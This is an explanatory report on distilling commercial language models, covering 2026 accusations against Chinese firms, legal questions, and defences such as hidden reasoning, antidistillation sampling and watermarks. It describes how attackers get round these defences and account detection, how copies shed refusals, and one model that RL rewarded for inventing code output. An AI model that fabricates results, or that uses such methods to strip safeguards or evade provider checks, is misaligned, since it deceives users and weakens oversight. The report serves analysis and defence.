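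Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, only a small part of what a commercial model can do. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on 100,000 recordings of other models carrying out tasks on a computer, and its average score over seven benchmarks rose from 22.8% to 44.8%. Scores rose on all five of the benchmarks that the researchers had not used during development.

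The gain ranged from 3.5 points on a programming benchmark to 41 points on one involving medical records. Before training, the model scored only 6.8% on the medical benchmark, so it may have mostly learned the basics of operating as an agent.

The choice of training tasks also made a large difference. In smaller experiments, models trained on data about fixing software bugs scored 32.3% on a bug-fixing benchmark and 6.4% on a command-line benchmark. Models trained on data from a forum for computer users scored 13.3% and 10.9%. Abilities carried over to other tasks more than Gudibande and colleagues found, but an imitator still improves most on the tasks its queries cover.

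### Adding reinforcement learning

In supervised training the model learns from someone else's solutions. In reinforcement learning it learns from its own attempts. DeepSeek's version worked roughly as follows:

1. The model writes 16 solutions to a problem.
2. A program checks each final answer and gives a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Training makes the better solutions more likely and the worse ones less likely. The weight on each solution is (r − mean) / standard deviation, calculated over the 16 rewards.

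If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right solution gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from the problem, so the method can only strengthen what the model already gets right some of the time. It also needs answers that a program can check, so it suits mathematics and code better than essays.

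An attacker could use reinforcement learning instead of imitation, or after it. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) compared these options on eight base models, using the same questions for imitation and reinforcement learning. The teacher was a 14B Qwen model, or a 1.5B one for the smallest student. The scores are averages over three mathematics benchmarks.

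| Base model | Untrained | Distillation | Reinforcement learning | Distillation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3 | 35.8 | 40.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5 | 61.1 | 64.6 | 65.1 |
| Gemma2-2B | 10.6 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2 | 19.8 | 24.3 | 30.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.0 | 80.1 | 82.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.2 | 84.7 | 79.3 | – |
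| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.1 | 36.6 | 64.7 | – |

Reinforcement learning beat distillation on seven of the eight models. The exception, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, tended to write Python code and then make up the code's output. Reinforcement learning encouraged this because it often gave the right answer, while distillation trained it away because the teacher's solutions contained no code.

The combination did best on all five models tested. It beat reinforcement learning alone by 6 to 7 points for Llama and Gemma but by only 0.5 to 1.3 for the Qwen models, a lead so small that chance might explain some of it.

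Javaheri and colleagues explain the pattern through the loss behind Kim and Rush's method, −Σ q log p, where q is the teacher's probability and p is the student's. The loss becomes very large if the student gives almost no probability to something the teacher might well write. The student therefore spreads its probability widely, including over some wrong answers. Reinforcement learning instead concentrates probability on a few solutions that work.

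As a result, distillation improved the student's accuracy on a single attempt less than its chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts. Reinforcement learning can then make those occasional successes more frequent.

The researchers lacked the computing power to test the combination on models above 3 billion parameters, but separate results suggest that it works on larger ones. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, lists models that other teams made by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's distilled copies. On AIME 2024, one based on the 7B copy scored 69.8%, up from 55.5%. One based on the 32B copy scored 79.7%, up from 72.6%, which put it level with R1.

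The evidence that reinforcement learning beats distillation is weaker for large models. In DeepSeek's tests with Qwen2.5-32B, reinforcement learning alone reached 47.0% on AIME 2024, while distillation from R1 reached 72.6%. Javaheri and colleagues compared two public models built on the same base. The one trained with reinforcement learning averaged 93.6%, and the one distilled from R1 averaged 91.4%. But their benchmarks were easier, and another team did the reinforcement learning.

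They also limited answers to 2,048 tokens in their standard evaluation, which would cut off many of the long solutions that copies of R1 write. Their results are better evidence about copying modest teachers that write short solutions than about copying a leading reasoning model.

### How much of the 2023 claim survives?

The emphasis on base models has held up best. Training on the same 817 examples produced a strong mathematical reasoner from one 32B model but a poor one from its predecessor. The warning about human ratings also stands, since the later work offers no evidence that casual readers can tell whether a copy is competent or merely fluent.

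A modest amount of imitation data can improve a model's problem solving. Training on 1,000 reasoning traces nearly doubled one model's score on AIME, a math competition. Earlier work fairly concluded that such data does little for problem solving, but it trained LLaMA, a weaker model, on chat answers.

Whether imitation can transfer a target's factual knowledge is still an open question. The later studies mostly tested reasoning and computer tasks, and the GPQA scores of the smaller R1 copies suggest that knowledge is harder to copy. An imitator who wants to match the target's factual knowledge probably still needs a base model of similar quality.

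Gudibande and colleagues predicted that imitation would most threaten companies whose advantage lay in fine-tuning rather than pretraining. Reasoning models made that threat more serious. Reinforcement learning is now the most compute-intensive part of training after the base model, according to Javaheri and colleagues, and an attacker who can obtain useful reasoning traces gets some of its benefit by paying only for the queries.

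## Who is accused of copying commercial models, and can providers prevent it?

In February 2026 Anthropic, an American company, accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get Claude's answers to over 16 million requests. OpenAI and Google also reported attacks that month. Lawfare, a legal and security site, reports that one attack Google cited involved 100,000 queries.

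In June, Anthropic told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had held another 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. On 8 September, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI named six companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven.

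| Company | Exchanges, Anthropic's February report | Exchanges, Anthropic's September report | Named by the US agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million, May to July | Yes |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July | Yes |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July | Yes |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000, 20 days in March and April | No |
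| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | Yes |
| SenseTime | – | No count | No |
| StepFun | – | – | Yes |

These figures count exchanges with Claude, not training examples. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude to help build its research software. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and passed off the answers as its own model's, but Anthropic says only that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of them.

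### How good is the evidence?

Anthropic has described its evidence without releasing it. It attributed the February campaigns using IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure details, and says other companies had in some cases seen the same actors. It says it traced the metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

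In the September report, Anthropic published domain names and an IP address for a network of fake dating apps, but nothing comparable for the distillation cases. Such details might help the accused avoid detection, but without them outsiders have to trust Anthropic, which competes with the accused and uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips.

The agencies' advisory lists twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3 and R1, but at least eight of them came out after DeepSeek had released both V3 (December 2024) and R1 (January 2025). The earliest of the eight, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025. Three others (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) came out in August and September 2025, after the period the agencies give.

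DeepSeek later released updated versions of both models, and the agencies may have meant those. But the original R1 cannot have learned from models that did not yet exist. It could have learned from GPT-4o, which is also on the list, but GPT-4o is so much weaker at mathematics that copying it can't explain R1's skill. Javaheri and colleagues note that DeepSeek rebutted the original allegations in 2025.

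The two September documents also seem inconsistent about who targeted Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's top generally available model at the time. The agencies write that Moonshot took significant data from it. Anthropic reports only one distillation case involving models of that class, and Zhipu is the only company it describes as targeting Fable.

Nobody has published a measurement of how much the accused companies have gained from copying. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' strategy, but they infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the copies do not match the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Anthropic said in February that the accused companies' advances depend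 "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but did not estimate the share. Measuring the gain would require training the same model with and without the copied data, which only the accused companies could do.

### Is it theft?

Breach of contract is the simplest charge. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so the accused would have broken its rules even if they had never trained a model on Claude's answers. Anthropic also says the resellers opened accounts with false identities and stolen credit cards, which would be fraud regardless of how the accounts were used.

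It is unsettled whether training on a model's answers is theft. American courts have held that copyright requires a human author, so a provider may have no copyright in what its model writes. The provider would also struggle to claim the answers as trade secrets, since it sells them to the public. It might have a stronger trade secret claim to reasoning traces that it hides.

Some companies that bought a model's outputs may not have had a contract with its provider. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market where resellers offer students, professors and programmers in China access to American models, often at 70% to 90% below the official price. The resellers keep prices low partly by selling logs of their customers' conversations to companies that train models. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts of this kind.

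The Chinese response has mostly defended the technique. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at SenseTime, a company Anthropic had not yet accused. Tian calls distillation standard across the industry and the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". He is right about the technique, which Anthropic and the US agencies also call legitimate, but his defense doesn't address the charges about fake accounts. Alibaba had not responded to the *Global Times* when the article appeared.

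The accused companies' own customers may have a stronger complaint than Anthropic does. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded customers' requests to Claude, probably without telling the customers. One request exposed working credentials for a Russian government database.

### Do copies lose the target's safeguards?

Anthropic argued in February that copies were unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards, and in September it said that safeguards do not transfer. This seems to contradict the results of Gudibande and colleagues, whose copies of ChatGPT learned to refuse questionable requests.

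The queries probably explain the difference. A copy will learn to refuse requests if its training data contains enough refusals. Gudibande and colleagues used conversations in which people had asked ChatGPT about many topics. An attacker who asks only for help with code will collect few refusals, and can delete those. Some safeguards, such as separate classifiers that block dangerous requests, sit outside the model, so training on the model's answers can't copy them.

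The attacker largely decides which restrictions the copy learns. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive queries, which suggests that DeepSeek was using Claude to teach its own model different restrictions from Claude's.

Anthropic also says that, in its own research, distilling a frontier model helped the copy develop dangerous biological and cyber capabilities, even when the exchanges used for training contained little about those subjects. That would matter more than the loss of refusals, but Anthropic gives no figures.

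### Finding the accounts

A single request rarely looks suspicious. Anthropic's example is a prompt asking for careful data analysis, which any customer might send. It becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations with coordinated timing. Anthropic uses classifiers to look for such patterns, tries to trace the accounts to one organisation, and bans them together.

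Banning accounts has not stopped the campaigns. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba moved to another pool. Anthropic now makes some suspicious users verify their identity, but Uren reports that the grey market already has ways to get around these checks.

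Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that see only the queries in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* Two detectors recognised an attack that generated its queries from templates and follow-up questions. Queries drawn from a fixed pool of existing datasets were largely indistinguishable from normal use. A company with real account data has much more evidence, but an attacker who forwards real customers' requests, as Moonshot allegedly did, will send very natural queries.

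Blocking a whole subject has worked at least once. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills but gave up because Fable's safeguards interfered. It then turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's model, whose safeguards it considered weaker.

### Hiding the reasoning

Since reasoning traces are such good training data, providers have stopped showing them in full. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic return summaries instead.

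Removing the reasoning from a model's answers altogether can hinder copying, at least in mathematics. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) trained a 7B Qwen model on the answers of a 14B one under nine defences. With no defence, the 7B model scored 67.8% on competition problems. When Jiang left only the final answers, it scored 31.4%. Its programming score did not fall, probably because a finished program already shows how to solve the problem. This defence also inconveniences customers, many of whom want to see the working.

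Summaries of a model's reasoning are better for customers but still reveal the main steps. To test whether that is enough for an attacker, Javaheri and colleagues reconstructed approximate traces from summaries and trained a 3B Llama model on them. At first it did worse than a model trained on the full traces, but after reinforcement learning there was essentially no gap on the harder mathematics tests. Results were similar with summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. A reconstruction can differ from the hidden trace as long as it shows the student model a workable way to reach the answer, which reinforcement learning can then make more reliable.

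These tests covered only small students and mathematics, so it is unclear how much a summary gives away to someone training a frontier model.

### Antidistillation sampling

Another approach is output perturbation, altering the answers so that they are worse training data. An early example, the 2020 defence by Wallace and colleagues, chose among finished translations. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) instead changes how each token is chosen as the target model generates its answer.

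As in the 2020 defence, the provider uses a model of its own, called a proxy, as a stand-in for the attacker's. For every token x that could come next, it wants to know how much worse the proxy would get if it trained on that token:

Δ(x) = ℓ(θ + η∇log p(x | θ)) − ℓ(θ)

Here θ stands for the proxy's parameters, p(x | θ) is the probability the proxy gives to x, η is the training step size, and ℓ is the proxy's loss on a set of problems, which rises as the proxy gets worse at solving them.

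Computing this directly would take a separate training step and a separate test for every token in the vocabulary. But for a very small step, Δ(x) is proportional to g · ∇log p(x | θ), where g is the gradient of ℓ. That product is also the rate at which log p(x | θ) changes as the parameters move in the direction g. The provider can therefore compute g once, make a second copy of the proxy shifted slightly in that direction, and compare the two:

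Δ̂(x) = [log p(x | θ + εg) − log p(x | θ)] / ε

where ε is a small number. The shifted copy is a slightly worse model, so Δ̂ is high for tokens that a slightly worse model would be more likely to write. Running each copy once gives the value for the whole vocabulary.

The target then picks its next token with a probability proportional to

exp(log p_T(x) / τ + λΔ̂(x))

where p_T is the target's own probability, τ is the temperature (higher values make the choice more random) and λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose that τ is 1 and the target gives one token a probability of 60% and another 30%. If λΔ̂ is 0.69 higher for the second token, its weight doubles relative to the first and the two become equally likely.

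Savani and colleagues used DeepSeek's 7B copy of R1 as the target, a 3B Qwen model as the proxy and a 3B Llama model as the student. They compared the defence with raising the temperature, which also spoils the answers. To push the student's accuracy below its level before training, they had to raise the temperature until the target's accuracy fell to 20%. With antidistillation sampling, the target could keep an accuracy of 70%. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, summarise the trade-off as the student losing about 40% of its accuracy while the target loses 20%.

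That is already a large loss for customers, and accuracy understates it. In one published sample, from a setting where the target was right 70.8% of the time, the target solved a problem about a painter's sales correctly, but only after writing "fiber" several times and stating that its main role was to provide XML-RPC requests. At a temperature that gave nearly the same accuracy, the sample was readable throughout, though its reasoning contained a mistake. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) therefore argues that a test of such a defence should also measure whether people can read and use the output.

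### What the attacker does next

Savani and colleagues assumed that the attacker would send each query once and train on whatever response it got. Libon and colleagues kept the same models and 5,231 school mathematics problems, but let the attacker make slightly more effort. They examined five defence strengths at which the target kept at least 70% accuracy.

Cleaning up repetitive passages in the collected text was enough to raise the student's accuracy above its untrained level at all five strengths. When the attacker could also send twice as many queries and ask again after wrong answers, the student almost fully recovered at the three weakest strengths. In services that let the user supply the start of the model's answer, the student nearly recovered at every strength, given enough queries. Anthropic has removed that feature from its recent models.

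Libon and colleagues point out that the defence makes it harder for a provider to use query limits to stop an attacker from asking again, because honest customers also get more wrong answers and will ask again too. At the stronger settings, an attacker who sent only as many queries as such a customer would need still recovered almost all of the student's accuracy.

Javaheri and colleagues trained the student on the collected text unchanged, then added reinforcement learning. The target was a 1.5B Qwen model and the student a 0.5B one. They tested the defence at three strengths, which cut the target's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86%. At the two lower strengths, the student did worse at first but almost caught up with an undefended copy after reinforcement learning. It also did better than a model trained by reinforcement learning alone, so the altered answers had still helped the attacker. At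 the highest strength, the damage to the student lasted, but the target was hardly worth copying. The researchers doubt that any provider would accept even the 10% loss.

Other ways of altering the output did no better in Jiang's benchmark, which tried nine defences on three tests. Of the 27 results, the only substantial success came from removing the reasoning in mathematics. In the other 26, the student kept at least 93% of the score it reached without a defence. Having another model paraphrase every answer had almost no effect. Replacing 30% of the answers with wrong ones mainly made the student worse at conversation, and would have misled customers 30% of the time. Jiang's attacker was also simple, using neither filtering nor reinforcement learning.

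The US agencies recommend altering answers only for suspected attackers, which would spare most customers. But the provider would first have to identify the attackers, and any customer it wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing why.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's text, made, for example, by slightly favouring certain words according to a secret rule. It doesn't prevent copying, but if a model trained on the text picks up the pattern, the provider can later detect it by testing the suspect model.

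Liu and colleagues tested three such methods with a 72B Qwen model as the target and a 7B one as the student, and found that the patterns did not reliably survive training. One method often left no detectable signal in the copy, and another sometimes moved the detector's score in the wrong direction. Rewriting the answers before training further weakened one of the signals but also made the copy less accurate and less faithful.

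The copies in this test learned from only 1,000 queries, and a pattern might build up over millions. If one survived at that scale, a provider could give outsiders evidence of copying that they could check themselves. The accusations of 2026 have so far lacked such evidence.
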